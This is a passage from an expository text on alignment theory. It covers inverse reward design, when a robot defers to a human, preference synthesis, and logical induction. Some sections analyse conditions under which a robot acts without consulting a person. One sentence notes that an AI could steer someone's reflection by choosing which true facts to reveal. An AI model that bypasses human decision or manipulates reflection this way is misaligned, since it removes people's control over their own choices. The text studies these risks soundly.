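It also isn't enough for the robot to know that the person is learning. The robot trained for the first strategy in the table helped all four of the weaker learners, but a person using that strategy gained only from that robot. These strategies are simple and artificial, and Chan and colleagues say they don't know how real people learn what they want. Their robot still needs a speaker model, here a model of how a person's requests depend on what she has experienced.

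### A stated reward as evidence

A designer may be able to recognise good behaviour in the situations she has thought about and have no view about any others. *Inverse Reward Design*, a 2017 paper by Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli and three co-authors, shows how a robot could treat the reward function she writes down as evidence about the true one. The robot assumes that she chose it because it leads to good behaviour in the environments she had in mind. If r is the true reward, r̃ the stated one and M those environments, then

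$$P(\tilde r\mid r,M)\propto \exp\big(\beta\,V_r(\tilde r,M)\big)$$

where V is how good, by the true reward, the behaviour is that r̃ produces in M, and β says how reliably she picks a good candidate. This is the rule for noisy choice that described the Boltzmann-rational cooks earlier, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* lists stated reward functions among the things to which researchers have extended it.

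In the paper's example, a designer wants a robot to cross grass and dirt to reach a target, and she does not consider that there might be lava. Her test environments contain none, so any value for lava would have produced the same behaviour there. The value her reward function gives lava is therefore no evidence of how bad lava is. A robot that takes the function literally may drive across the lava. A robot that uses the rule above keeps its original uncertainty about lava, and it goes around if it also plans for the worst of the rewards it still finds plausible.

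The same reasoning applies to the money conversation. Suppose Narrow and Broad agree about every ordinary situation and differ only about strange ones, such as a fortune that buys nothing. If the human had only ordinary situations in mind, she was equally likely to say "money" and to confirm it under either hypothesis, so the robot's credence in Narrow stays at 0.1. With the payoffs used for the trusting and wary robots, maximising money is worth −89 and serving her broad wants is worth −1, so the robot either asks her something else or does nothing.

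The human no longer has to know θ in full, but the robot has to know which situations she was thinking of. If it wrongly believes that she had considered being rich and despised, it will apply her answer to that case too. Inverse reward design also can't determine what she would want in a new situation. It can only detect that she hasn't told the robot yet. A robot that always plans for the worst could end up doing very little in an unfamiliar world.

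### A human who makes mistakes when comparing

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, begin with a human who has a utility function ν but can't apply it precisely. She sends the robot a list of comparisons between pairs of options, and the robot uses them to estimate ν. Economists call this a signalling game, because a player with private information sends a message to a player without it, who then acts. The closer two options are in utility, the more likely she is to choose the worse one:

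$$P(\text{she picks }x\text{ over }o)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\nu(x)-\nu(o)}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)$$

Here σ measures her imprecision, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. As in the off-switch game, the robot can carry out a new act x, keep the status quo o, or propose x and let her decide.

Suppose that σ is 1 and the robot is certain that x is worth 2 and o is worth 1. The human would accept x only 76% of the time, so leaving the decision to her is worth 1.76, and the robot chooses x without asking her. Now suppose the robot is unsure what x is worth and has a normal distribution for its value, with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. By the formula that Benavoli and colleagues derive, leaving the decision to her is now worth 2.26, because she will usually turn x down if it is bad, so the robot defers to her. With a standard deviation of 1, deferring is worth only 1.91,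 and the robot again acts alone. As before, the robot must be uncertain enough before it will defer to a human who makes mistakes.

Many machine-learning systems output a single best estimate of what someone wants. A robot that acts on such an estimate behaves as though it were certain, however poor the estimate is. Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 games in which the human sent 30 noisy comparisons. The robot with a single best estimate never let her decide. Three robots that represented their uncertainty did let her decide, and they made similar decisions even though two used fairly crude approximations.

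The simulation confirms the theorem but doesn't test it on people, and the robot knows the exact value of σ. The model also assumes that the human and the robot hold the same beliefs about the world. Benavoli and colleagues accept that the guarantee fails without this assumption, since two players with the same tastes but different beliefs can choose differently. This is a serious limitation because the robot is supposed to know more than the human does.

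### Forcing a choice

Some people can't rank certain pairs of options, however carefully they think. Their preferences are incomplete, because they neither prefer one option in the pair nor find the two equally good. Benavoli and colleagues represent such a person with several utility functions. Under one rule they consider, she prefers x to y only if x is at least as good according to every function and better according to at least one. Under another, x must be better according to every function.

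Suppose one job is 2 points better for someone's career than another, and 1.5 points worse for her friendships. If asked which she prefers, she would say she can't compare them. If pressed to choose, she has to weigh her career against her friendships, and she may do it a little differently each time. Suppose the weight she puts on her career averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. She will then pick the first job whenever that weight is above about 0.43, which is 76% of the time.

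The imprecise human in the last example also chose x over o 76% of the time, so a robot that assumes everyone has a single utility function can't distinguish the two people from these answers. It will conclude that the person choosing between jobs slightly prefers the first job and sometimes chooses the other by mistake, when in fact she has made no mistake. If one job were clearly better on both counts, she would choose it every time.

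More data makes the robot's error worse. After thousands of forced answers, it will be practically certain that she prefers the first job. It will then also have a reason to stop consulting her, because it is certain of her utility function and believes that she makes mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues argue that developers create the same problem when they ask people to pick the better of two chatbot answers, allow no other reply, and train on the results.

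Their remedy is to let people answer that they can't compare the options. In a small demonstration, a robot recovered two hidden utility functions, up to a change of scale, from 100 choices in which the simulated person could keep both options. They also prove that if the human is rational in this wider sense, letting her decide is never a dominated choice for the robot.

This guarantee only means that no alternative beats deferring by every one of her utilities, so the robot may defer but doesn't have to. In the model, the human also keeps the status quo unless the new act is clearly better. Someone who can't compare two jobs will therefore stay in the one she already has, even though she never made that substantive decision about her life.

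### Building a reward from partial preferences

Armstrong's agenda starts from partial preferences rather than a utility function. A partial preference, such as "I'd rather be rich than poor", exists inside one of a person's mental models and compares two situations that differ in a single respect. Each partial preference has a weight that reflects how strongly the person feels about it.

The AI collects the person's partial preferences by asking her short hypothetical questions, chosen to disturb her normal frame of mind as little as possible. It extends each partial preference to situations she hasn't thought about, puts them all on a common scale, and combines them into one utility function. Her preferences about her own preferences, such as a wish to be more generous, can raise or lower the weights of the others. By default, Armstrong would add up the weighted scores. For preferences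 about what kind of person she is, he considers a rule closer to taking the lowest score, because they seem more fragile than preferences about the world.

In this example with invented numbers, an AI has found three equally weighted partial preferences in the woman who said "money" and has scored three possible lives from 0 to 10 on each preference.

| Life | Money | Standing | What she can buy | Sum | Lowest score |
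|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fortune that buys nothing, and everyone despises her | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Modest comfort and good friends | 4 | 7 | 6 | 17 | 4 |
| Great wealth and few friends | 9 | 3 | 9 | 21 | 3 |

An AI that took "money" as the whole of θ would choose the first life. Neither method of synthesis would, because her other preferences count against it. An AI that adds the scores will make her wealthy with few friends, while one that goes by the lowest score will give her modest comfort. Armstrong hopes the details of the method won't matter much. In this example she avoids being despised under either method, but the choice of method decides which of two very different lives she gets.

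He aims for a single utility function because he thinks it is more likely than other kinds of goals to stay the same when an AI modifies itself.

Extending a partial preference to new situations may be the hardest step. Someone may value happy conscious experiences without being able to tell which physical systems have them. To turn this into a preference between all possible worlds, the AI would have to solve the old philosophical problem of which systems are conscious. In discussing the agenda, Armstrong agreed that machine learning could not yet do this. He assigns the problem to an earlier stage, in which the AI works out what the person's mental symbols refer to, but that stage is also unsolved.

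### Telling preferences from mistakes

Any method that learns from what people do has to separate what they want from how well they pursue it. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner that turns R into behaviour. If a perfectly rational planner with reward R would do what she does, so would a perfectly anti-rational planner with reward −R, because it always makes the choice that −R ranks worst. She might also have no preferences and act by reflex. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching her for longer won't help.

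*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* reports that a preference for simpler models can't rule out anti-rational explanations. Changing only two signs turns the rational explanation into the anti-rational one, so they are about equally simple.

One person might want the slot machine arms to pay out, and request the same arm after a win and a different one after a loss. Another might want them to pay nothing but respond to feedback perversely, so that she follows the same pattern. Their requests are the same, yet the robot should give the first person the arms that pay most and the second the arms that pay least. This problem didn't arise in the experiments by Chan and colleagues because the robot started with an assumption about how the human learns.

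One reply is to assume that people make reasonable use of limited time and mental effort, an assumption researchers call resource rationality. It allows for many ordinary mistakes, such as acting out of habit to save the effort of planning, but it excludes people who carefully do the opposite of what they want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests that this assumption may avoid the problem, and recommends it partly because it tries to make sense of people as rational. It seems sensible to build into a robot, but it comes from the robot's designers rather than the data, and it could mislead the robot about someone whose bad habits have nothing to do with saving effort.

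Armstrong's own reply is to look inside the person. If partial preferences are features of her mental models, two people who behave identically can have different preferences. He acknowledges that counting these particular features as preferences is a choice, since nothing in the brain requires it. His approach also depends on finding "rich" and "I wish" in someone's neurons or in her answers to questions, and misinterpreting these would cause the same trouble as a wrong planner.

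### Whether there is a true reward

In an assistance game, the robot can be very unsure about θ. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) objects that the robot is unsure only about which utility function the human has, and can't represent the possibility that she has none.

Suppose designers gave the robot a credence of 0.3 that the human has no utility function. The robot chooses an act by averaging the act's value over its hypotheses, but this hypothesis doesn't give acts any value to average. The designers could leave it out of the calculation, but then the robot would act just as if it were certain that she had a utility function. They could also give the act some value under the hypothesis, but that amounts to supplying a utility function for her.

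Spizzirri takes the possibility seriously because of the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common measure. If Berlin is right, the robot has no correct weights to discover, and a function that ranks all outcomes must suppress some of these conflicts or leave something out. Berlin's view is influential but disputed, and Spizzirri makes this part of the argument conditional on it.

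*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* reaches a more moderate conclusion. It cites experiments in which people had incomplete preferences, and infers that a utility function is at best an approximation. In its proposed model of human choice, a person first judges the options by each of her values separately. She then trades the values off against one another as far as she is able and willing to, which may leave some options unranked, and acts on the result. Learning a reward is then reasonable for narrow tasks where people do accept such trade-offs. The house-building assistant probably had a task of this kind, since most people can weigh the position of a block against other things they want.

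Benavoli and colleagues propose a robot that learns several utilities at once, so that it can represent a person who has no single ranking of the options. Spizzirri replies that this only postpones the problem, because when the robot acts it must still pick one of the options that no other option beats. It can use a hidden set of weights, choose arbitrarily, or ask the human every time, which would be impractical for a system that makes many decisions.

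This describes the options fairly, but people face the same ones. The woman with two job offers also has to choose, and her choice doesn't prove that career and friendship had a common measure. A robot might serve her well by asking her about the few decisions she would care about and making the rest arbitrarily. But it can recognise those few only if it hasn't treated her hesitation as noise.

### Who chooses the method of synthesis

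If the reward doesn't exist until someone constructs it, how they construct it partly determines what it will be. In the example of the three lives, whoever chooses between adding the scores and taking the lowest decides whether great wealth can make up for a lack of friends. That is a value judgment, and it can't be checked against any further fact about what she truly wants.

Spizzirri argues that the human's higher-level preferences can't settle the question, because they are also values and conflict in the same way, so an appeal to them either goes on forever or stops at an arbitrary point. Constructivists in ethics, who hold that moral truths are whatever the right rational procedure would produce, don't avoid the difficulty, because they disagree about the procedure. Designers can't learn which constructivist is right by watching how people behave.

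Armstrong would accept much of this. He says he designed his method to be adequate rather than elegant. The designers chose to have it handle preferences about preferences in a fixed order, start from a default rule that those preferences can modify only in certain ways, and leave room for people to check the result before an AI acts on it.

Spizzirri's argument shows that no method is neutral, but it doesn't show that all methods are equally bad. Both methods in the example at least kept the woman from being despised. If most reasonable methods agreed about what counts as a disaster, the arbitrary part of the choice would matter much less. Armstrong's agenda relies on such agreement, which an example with three invented lives can't establish.

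Spizzirri would prefer a system whose values, and the concepts it uses to express them, stay open to revision through continuing contact with people. Regular retraining doesn't count, because it replaces one fixed target with another. Spizzirri acknowledges that nobody knows whether this openness is possible. Even an open system would need a way to tell whether a change improved or corrupted its values, and whoever supplied that test would again be making a choice about values.

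Once designers choose a method and whose answers it will use, the reward is as definite as a digit of pi. But an AI would still have to guess it, because Armstrong's synthesis would draw on millions of answers to hypothetical questions that nobody will ever ask.

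## Logical uncertainty: knowing the premises but not the consequences

To guess the result of a synthesis that nobody has carried out, an AI needs a credence about the output of a calculation, but standard probability theory, which assumes logical omniscience, doesn't allow it to guess. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, show how one rule of probability leads to this. Whenever A implies B, B is true either along with A or without it, so

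$$P(B)=P(A)+P(B\text{ and not }A)\ \ge\ P(A)$$

Anyone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must therefore be certain of every theorem, including those whose shortest proofs would fill a library.

The best-known argument for the rules of probability has the same requirement. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that if your credences break the rules, a bookmaker can sell you a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose you would pay 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a certain digit of pi is odd, and the digit is even. Pi is the same in every possible world, so a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can sell you the ticket and be certain to keep your 50 cents, even though your only fault is having calculated less.

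### Values as an unfinished calculation

A woman wants to divide forty possessions between her two children so that the shares are as nearly equal in value as possible. She has a list of what each item is worth, but there are about 550 billion ways to divide them. Unless there is a tie for the best division, the values and her goal determine whether the piano and the clock should go to the same child, but she has no idea whether they should. If an AI asks her and she says yes, she is guessing at a consequence of what she wants.

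She hasn't done the sum. Her principle is precise, and she isn't using a word loosely, as the woman who said "money" may have been. An AI that did the sum would know more than she does about what her principle requires, without having learned anything about her that she doesn't know herself.

On one view, all her values are like this. She already holds the principles, and what she would want on reflection follows from them by a long calculation. On the opposing view, reflection creates the answer. Suppose she also thinks that things should go to whoever would look after them, which would give most of the valuable pieces to her daughter. She has never had to choose between this principle and equality. If nothing about her already settles the choice, she will make it when she thinks it over, and until then the AI can only predict her decision.

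The two views call for different behaviour from the AI. If there is an output, the AI can help by calculating it, and may have to tell her that she is wrong about what she wants. If there isn't, an AI that announces a result has made her decision for her. Even in the clear case, she might see the equal division, recoil from it and give up the principle. The AI would then have calculated correctly without finding what she wanted on reflection.

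One possible test is to change the order in which she considers the arguments. Correct arithmetic gives the same total in any order. Suppose she would choose equality after hearing the arguments in one order and care after hearing them in the other. Whether this means there was never anything to find out depends on how a reasoner with limited time responds to arguments even when there is a definite answer.

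### Early repairs

Philosophers have tried for decades to weaken the rules so that a person can be ignorant of logic without being irrational. Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 that the rules should depend on what is possible for all the person knows. On his approach, she has to give B at least as much credence as A only once she knows that A implies B. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this leaves open what her credences should be before anyone finds the proof. She could be 99% sure, for no reason, that the googolth digit of pi is a 7 without breaking any rule.

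Daniel Garber (1983) treated "A implies B" as a separate statement with its own credence. His main constraint was that someone certain of both A and "A implies B" must be certain of B. He wanted to explain how old evidence can support a new theory. For example, astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein's general relativity accounted for it. They were already certain of the oddity, so conditioning on it could not raise their credence in the theory. But Einstein could still learn that his theory implied the oddity, and this could raise his credence in the theory.

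In 2004, Haim Gaifman suggested that people need to be coherent only about a small set of sentences that they are considering at the time, along with the combinations they can form from them. Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern had by then modified Hintikka's possible-worlds model of knowledge. In their awareness logic, an agent explicitly knows p only if it knows p in Hintikka's sense and is also aware of p:

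$$X p = K p \wedge A p$$

A designer can choose which sentences the agent is aware of, such as those it could prove within an hour. The agent can then explicitly know A and "A implies B" without explicitly knowing B. But awareness has no degrees, so while the logic can represent an agent that hasn't worked out a digit of pi, it doesn't specify that the agent should have a credence of 0.1 that the digit is 7.

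### What no program can compute

Hilary Putnam set two conditions for a theory that assigns probabilities to scientific hypotheses. Its language must be rich enough to state the hypotheses, and its probabilities must be accessible to the people who use the theory. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, take the first condition to require at least the language of arithmetic, and show how badly this requirement conflicts with the second condition.

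They begin with a framework that Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982. It gives every truth of arithmetic a probability of 1, whether or not anyone has proved it, and leaves uncertainty only about empirical matters. No formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities, so no program can compute them. The proof uses Alfred Tarski's theorem that arithmetic can't define its own truths. If you number all the sentences, formulas about numbers can double as statements about sentences. If one of those formulas defined the probabilities, a standard construction would produce a sentence L equivalent to "L does not have probability 1". Since a sentence of arithmetic has probability 1 exactly when it is true, L would be true exactly when it was false, which is impossible.

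Gaifman and Snir knew about this and asked only for a definition of the probabilities of simple empirical sentences, which determine the probabilities of all other sentences. Mercier and colleagues reply that these simple sentences contain no arithmetic except numerals, which defeats the purpose of having a rich language.

Suppose only sentences provable from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, are required to have probability 1. Gaifman and Snir also use a natural rule, called Gaifman's condition, that forces other true sentences to have probability 1 too. Under this rule, the probability that some number has a property is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n numbers has it. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is true, a finite check proves each instance, so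 every instance has probability 1, and by Gaifman's condition so does the whole conjecture. If it is false, a finite check proves a counterexample, so the conjecture has probability 0. Its probability would therefore match the truth even if no proof existed. Mercier and colleagues extend this argument to every sentence of arithmetic, so Tarski's theorem applies again.

The problem is easier without Gaifman's condition. You can go through all the sentences in order and accept each one unless it contradicts the axioms and what you have already accepted, in which case you accept its negation. Accepted sentences get probability 1 and the rest get 0, and averaging several such lists gives values in between. No program can reliably check for contradictions, but a program can assume there are none and revise its list whenever it finds one. Its answer for each sentence changes only finitely many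 times, so it eventually settles on the correct one.

Mercier and colleagues prove that one can't do better while still giving every theorem probability 1. A program that could compute the probabilities could go through the sentences one by one, choosing either the sentence or its negation, whichever it could confirm had a positive probability together with its earlier choices. It would generate a complete and consistent set of sentences that included every theorem, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out. So no computer could be a logically omniscient agent. They also see little use in a procedure that is right only in the end, because at no point could you tell how close its current answer was, or even whether it was too high or too low.

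### A teacher who tells only the truth

A designer might settle for an agent whose credences respect only the rules for "and", "or" and "not", which a program can manage. The agent would then condition on each further theorem when somebody proves it. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016), Abram Demski showed that whoever picks the theorems can move such an agent's credence in an unsettled statement to almost any value.

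Suppose the agent gives A and B a credence of 1/2 each and treats them as independent, so each of the four combinations of true and false has credence 1/4. A teacher proves to it that A implies B. This rules out the case where A is true and B is false. A is true in only one of the three remaining cases, so the agent's credence in A falls to 1/3. If the teacher had instead proved that not-A implies B, the agent's credence in A would have risen to 2/3.

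The teacher can repeat this with a new B each time. Each proof of the form "A implies B" halves the agent's odds on A, so after ten proofs the odds are 1 to 1,024. Twenty proofs of the form "not-A implies B" then raise the odds to 1,024 to 1. The teacher can do this without lying, because if B is a theorem that the agent hasn't recognised yet, "A implies B" and "not-A implies B" are both theorems, whether or not A is true.

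The teacher can always find another such theorem. Suppose that, conditional on A, the agent gave every theorem a credence above 0.6. It would then give every refutable sentence a credence below 0.4, because the negation of such a sentence is a theorem. A program could use these credences to separate all the theorems from all the refutable sentences, but logicians have proved that no program can do this. So some theorem B has a credence of at most 0.6 given A, and a proof that A implies B cuts the odds on A by at least 40%. The agent is still a program after any finite number of lessons, so the same argument applies again.

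Each of these updates follows Bayes' rule from a true premise, but the agent has ignored how its informant chose what to reveal, as in the Monty Hall puzzle. Demski found that conditioning on somebody having proved B, instead of on B, isn't enough to fix this.

The example also undermines the test for whether a person's values are already settled. Even if A is a theorem, the agent's opinion of it would still depend on the order in which it learns things. Similarly, the woman dividing her possessions might reach different conclusions after hearing the arguments in different orders, even if there was an answer to discover. If she does, an AI could steer her reflection a long way by choosing which true consequences of her principles to point out.

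### An agent that can't be trolled

Demski had left open whether some other way of updating could prevent this, and in 2018 he described a solution by Sam Eisenstat. Eisenstat's agent has a speaker model for mathematics. It assumes that the teacher draws sentences at random according to fixed positive weights that add up to 1, skipping any sentence that contradicts the earlier ones under the rules for "and", "or" and "not". When the teacher announces a sentence, the agent conditions on the fact that the teacher has just announced it.

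Suppose A and not-A each have a weight of 0.001, and nothing announced so far contradicts either. The agent thinks there is at least a 0.001 chance that the next announcement will be A, so its credence in A is at least 0.001. The same reasoning about not-A puts its credence in A at no more than 0.999. No selection of theorems can push that credence outside these limits until A or not-A is refuted. Demski also reports that the agent's credences converge to a coherent set in the long run, even if the real teacher doesn't choose at random.

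This answers the trolling theorem, but the agent reasons poorly about mathematics. A complicated sentence might have a weight of one in a billion, so the teacher can mislead the agent a great deal for a time. The agent also learns nothing from patterns. Even after it has seen proofs of the first thousand cases of a regularity, its credence in the next case stays the same unless an announced sentence links them by "and", "or" or "not", because it believes that the teacher was drawing sentences at random.

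### Sentences as tickets

To model how an agent learns logic, Garrabrant and colleagues replaced conditioning with logical induction, in which the agent posts a new list of prices for sentences every day. The price of a sentence serves as the agent's credence in it. If the price is 0.1, the agent will buy or sell for 10 cents a ticket that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.

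A program called a deductive process keeps a list of proved sentences. It can add sentences each day but never removes any. On day n, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The agent is supposed to assign sensible probabilities to sentences long before they reach the list.

Its prices have to withstand traders, which are programs that place orders each day using all the prices so far. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to prepare its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader doesn't need to interpret the sentences. For example, one simple trader compares the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation, then buys the cheaper ticket and sells the more expensive one.

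Some tickets are on sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. To value them, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of labelling sentences true or false that fits the list so far under the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and value the trader's holdings under each labelling. Suppose a trader buys ten tickets on X at 20 cents and ten on Y at 30 cents, paying $5 in all. Neither X nor Y is provable, but "X or Y" is. Once "X or Y" is on the list, at least one of the two is true under every remaining labelling, so the tickets are worth at least $10.

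A trader exploits the market if its possible worth never drops below some fixed floor but rises without limit. If the prices never changed, the trader in X and Y could do this by making the same purchase every day. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market, and an agent whose prices meet it is a logical inductor. The criterion is a weaker version of the Dutch book standard. A bookmaker who happens to have calculated one digit can still take 50 cents from the agent, but no efficient program can keep winning without limit while risking only a fixed amount.

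### Setting the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues also show how to compute such prices. Their algorithm first lists all the efficient traders by pairing every program with every permitted time limit and cancelling a program's orders on any day it exceeds its limit.

The algorithm then gives each trader a budget and scales down the trader's orders so that it can't lose more than that budget under any labelling that the proofs still allow. Without this step, a trader that kept doubling its stake could outweigh the others.

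Next, the algorithm merges the traders into one combined trader. Trader k joins on day k, with one copy for each whole-dollar budget b, and each copy's orders are weighted by $2^{-k-b}$. If any trader could exploit the prices, one of its copies would have a large enough budget to do so, and the combined trader would receive a fixed fraction of that copy's winnings. The combined trader can lose at most $2 from all the other copies together, so it would exploit the prices too. The agent therefore only has to set prices that the combined trader cannot exploit.

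Finally, the algorithm looks for prices at which the combined trader can't gain. Let V(φ) be the price of a sentence φ, and let T(φ) be the number of tickets on it that the combined trader would buy at the current prices, counting sales as negative. Now adjust every price in the direction of demand, keeping it between 0 and 1:

$$V'(\varphi)=\max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ V(\varphi)+T(\varphi))\big)$$

The traders' orders must change continuously with the prices, so this adjustment is continuous too. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined trader buys only tickets that cost $1 and sells only tickets that cost nothing, so it can't make a profit under any labelling. If a trader instead bought a ticket at any price below 50 cents and sold one at any higher price, there might be no such list of prices.

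A program can't always find these prices exactly, so it searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the combined trader gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day n. Over all days, that adds up to less than $1, so the combined trader doesn't exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

### One digit of pi

Let Sₙ be the sentence "the 10ⁿth decimal digit of pi is a 7". For example, S₁₀₀ concerns the googolth digit. A program can write down Sₙ quickly even when n is large, but every known method for determining whether Sₙ is true takes a number of steps that grows roughly as fast as 10ⁿ.

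At first, no trader in the mix has placed an order on S₁₀₀, and its price is 0 by default. Now suppose two traders start trading these sentences (the figures are invented). At a price of p, the first, which expects one decimal in ten to be a 7, buys 3 × (0.1 − p) tickets, and the second, which favors sevens, buys 0.5 − p. Their orders cancel out when p is 0.2, with the second trader buying 0.3 of a ticket and the first selling it.

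Both traders also trade on the earlier sentences, which reach the list of proved results much sooner. The 10th, 100th and 1,000th decimals of pi are 5, 9 and 9, so S₁, S₂ and S₃ are all false. The trader that favors sevens loses 6 cents on each. If one decimal in ten is a 7, it will keep losing 3 cents per sentence on average, and its orders will shrink as its budget runs down. Once its orders are a tenth of their original size, they cancel out the other trader's at a price of about 0.11.

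The price of S₁₀₀ comes to reflect the record of similar sentences long before anyone could calculate the googolth decimal. Once the list includes S₁₀₀ or its negation, any other trader can make money until the price moves to 1 or 0.

A general theorem by Garrabrant and colleagues implies that the price of Sₙ on day n approaches 0.1 if no efficient method, even one that uses the prices, can pick out cases where sevens are more or less common than one in ten. It is an assumption that pi's decimals are unpredictable in this way. The theorem does not give the price of S₁₀₀ on day 100, because it does not specify how large n has to be before the price is close to 0.1.

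The prices of related sentences also become consistent with each other. Exactly one of the ten claims "the decimal is a 0" to "the decimal is a 9" is true. If their prices add up to $1.20, a trader can sell one ticket on each, collect $1.20 and eventually pay out $1, without knowing anything about the decimal. The total price on day n of the nth set of ten claims therefore approaches $1 as n grows.

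### What else the criterion guarantees

The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept falling to 0.4 and rising to 0.6, a trader could buy at 0.4 or below and sell at 0.6 or above, making at least 20 cents each time without risking more than the cost of a ticket. Prices converge whatever program decides the order of the proofs, so the selective teacher who misled Demski's agent can't keep a logical inductor's prices swinging forever. In the limit the prices are coherent, with every theorem at 1 and every refutable sentence at 0.

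Logical inductors also recognise patterns before they are proved. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this for any input without running the program on it. On day n, the inductor assigns a probability to the claim that the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2. This probability approaches 1 as n grows, even if running the program on input n takes far more than n days. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after verifying enough of them.

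Calibration is less straightforward. Consider the sentences in a sequence that the agent prices near 0.8 on their assigned day. If the proportion of them that are true settles down, it settles near 80%, but it may never settle. Suppose sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and all the sentences in a block are true or false together, depending on one unpredictable digit. A price of 0.5 is right for each sentence, yet after a block of a billion true ones, nearly all the sentences the agent priced at 0.5 have turned out to be true. For sequences like this, the theorem guarantees only that the proportion of true sentences keeps returning close to the price.

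Lindley exempted logic from Cromwell's rule, but Garrabrant and colleagues extend a weak form of it to unproved sentences. If the axioms don't refute a sentence, its price can't settle at 0. If it did, a trader could spend 50 cents on a ticket when the price fell below 1/2, 25 cents on another when it fell below 1/4, and so on. The trader would collect an unlimited number of tickets for no more than $1, and the proofs would never rule out that they were all winners. The criterion requires little on any given day, though, so the price can be 0 on a particular day. You could even set every price to 0 on day 23 and the agent would still be a logical inductor, as long as the other days' prices stayed the same. A Bayesian would never recover from that, but the agent can because it doesn't get tomorrow's prices by conditioning today's.

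The criterion avoids the limit that Mercier and colleagues derived from Tarski's theorem because logical inductors don't satisfy Gaifman's condition. Take a program that never halts, although the axioms can't prove it. For any fixed number of steps, the price of "it halts within that many steps" goes to 0. But the price of "it halts eventually" settles somewhere above 0. In the long run, the agent stops expecting the program to halt within any time you could name, without settling into certainty that the program runs forever. (Similar theorems cover its beliefs about its own prices.)

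### No deadline and no budget

All these guarantees describe what happens eventually, and no program can calculate when. Suppose a program could tell you, for any theorem and any margin, the day after which the theorem's price would stay within that margin of 1. You could then test any sentence by searching for a proof while also checking, for smaller and smaller margins, whether its price was ever too low after the relevant day. If the sentence isn't a theorem, its price stays away from 1 in the long run, so it would fail the check for some margin. This procedure would decide whether any given sentence is a theorem, which no program can do.

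A program can approach the limiting prices only at an unknown rate, so they are the kind of probability function that Mercier and colleagues call unsatisfying. They contrast this with statistics, where sensible scientists rely on a large-sample result only when they know it converges at a reasonable rate. Logical induction offers more than a limit, since prices can reflect a pattern long before the relevant proofs exist, but the day on which they start to do so is also unknown.

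The algorithm is also extremely slow. To enforce the budgets, it checks every way of labelling the traded sentences true or false that the proofs allow, and fifty sentences can have more than a quadrillion labellings. It then finds prices by trying one list after another. Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are not for practical use. They compare them to Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that no computer can carry out but that resembles many practical methods for combining the advice of several predictors. The algorithm also has no way to prioritise important questions, so it will price irrelevant sentences even when a decision depends on others.

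Garrabrant and colleagues left others to work out how running time trades off against speed of convergence. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, presents logical induction to mathematicians with the 2016 criterion unchanged, and gives neither a more efficient algorithm nor a rate of convergence. He suggests using it when two programs can read each other's code and one must judge whether the other will cooperate before it has a proof either way. The probability that a logical inductor assigns to "the other program cooperates" is a reasonable credence, but the program has to act on a particular day, and the theorems don't establish whether that day's probability is accurate. Mercier and colleagues don't discuss logical induction, and they conclude that they are still unsure how to define a computable probability function that learns logic. One idea they suggest is to spread probability over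 "impossible worlds", sets of sentences that may contradict one another.

A robot trying to predict Armstrong's synthesis would also have trouble generalizing from small syntheses to large ones. Suppose it had a model of the woman who said "money" detailed enough to compute her answer to any question. "The synthesis ranks modest comfort above great wealth" would then be a claim about a calculation, and a logical inductor could assign it a probability. Its traders would learn from syntheses based on ten or a hundred questions, just as they learned from the early decimals of pi. But a synthesis based on millions of questions might differ systematically from these, and until someone finished a few large ones, no trader would lose money by assuming that they match the small ones.

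## Agents that trust their own proofs and beliefs

An agent that finishes a long calculation usually stores the result and discards the working. Later it finds a note in its memory that it has established p, and wants to use p. The electrician's log misled her because her colleague was sometimes wrong. But suppose this agent has true axioms and never makes a mistake, so everything it establishes is true. It still can't always justify the step from "I have established p" to "p", and if it adopts that step as a general rule about itself, it can derive a contradiction.

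### The knower paradox

The philosophers David Kaplan and Richard Montague published the best-known version of the problem in 1960. In a simplified form, let S be the sentence "The agent does not know S." Suppose the agent knows S. Whatever it knows is true, so S is true, and the agent doesn't know S. That is a contradiction, so the agent doesn't know S. So S is true, and we have just proved it. The agent can follow the same proof, and if it knows whatever it has proved, it knows S, which is again a contradiction.

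The argument assumes that whatever the agent knows is true, that the agent knows this about itself, and that it knows what it has proved from things it knows. The first assumption is part of what knowledge means. A bounded agent often fails to know the consequences of what it knows, but this proof is only a few lines long, so lack of time is unlikely to explain a failure here. The natural assumption to give up is therefore the second, the agent's general knowledge that whatever it knows is true.

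Hintikka's possible-worlds model avoids the paradox because it treats what an agent knows as a set of worlds, and no set of worlds is identical to the set where the agent doesn't know it. The paradox arises only for agents that store their knowledge as sentences and can refer to those sentences, such as programs that reason about their own code.

### Löb's theorem

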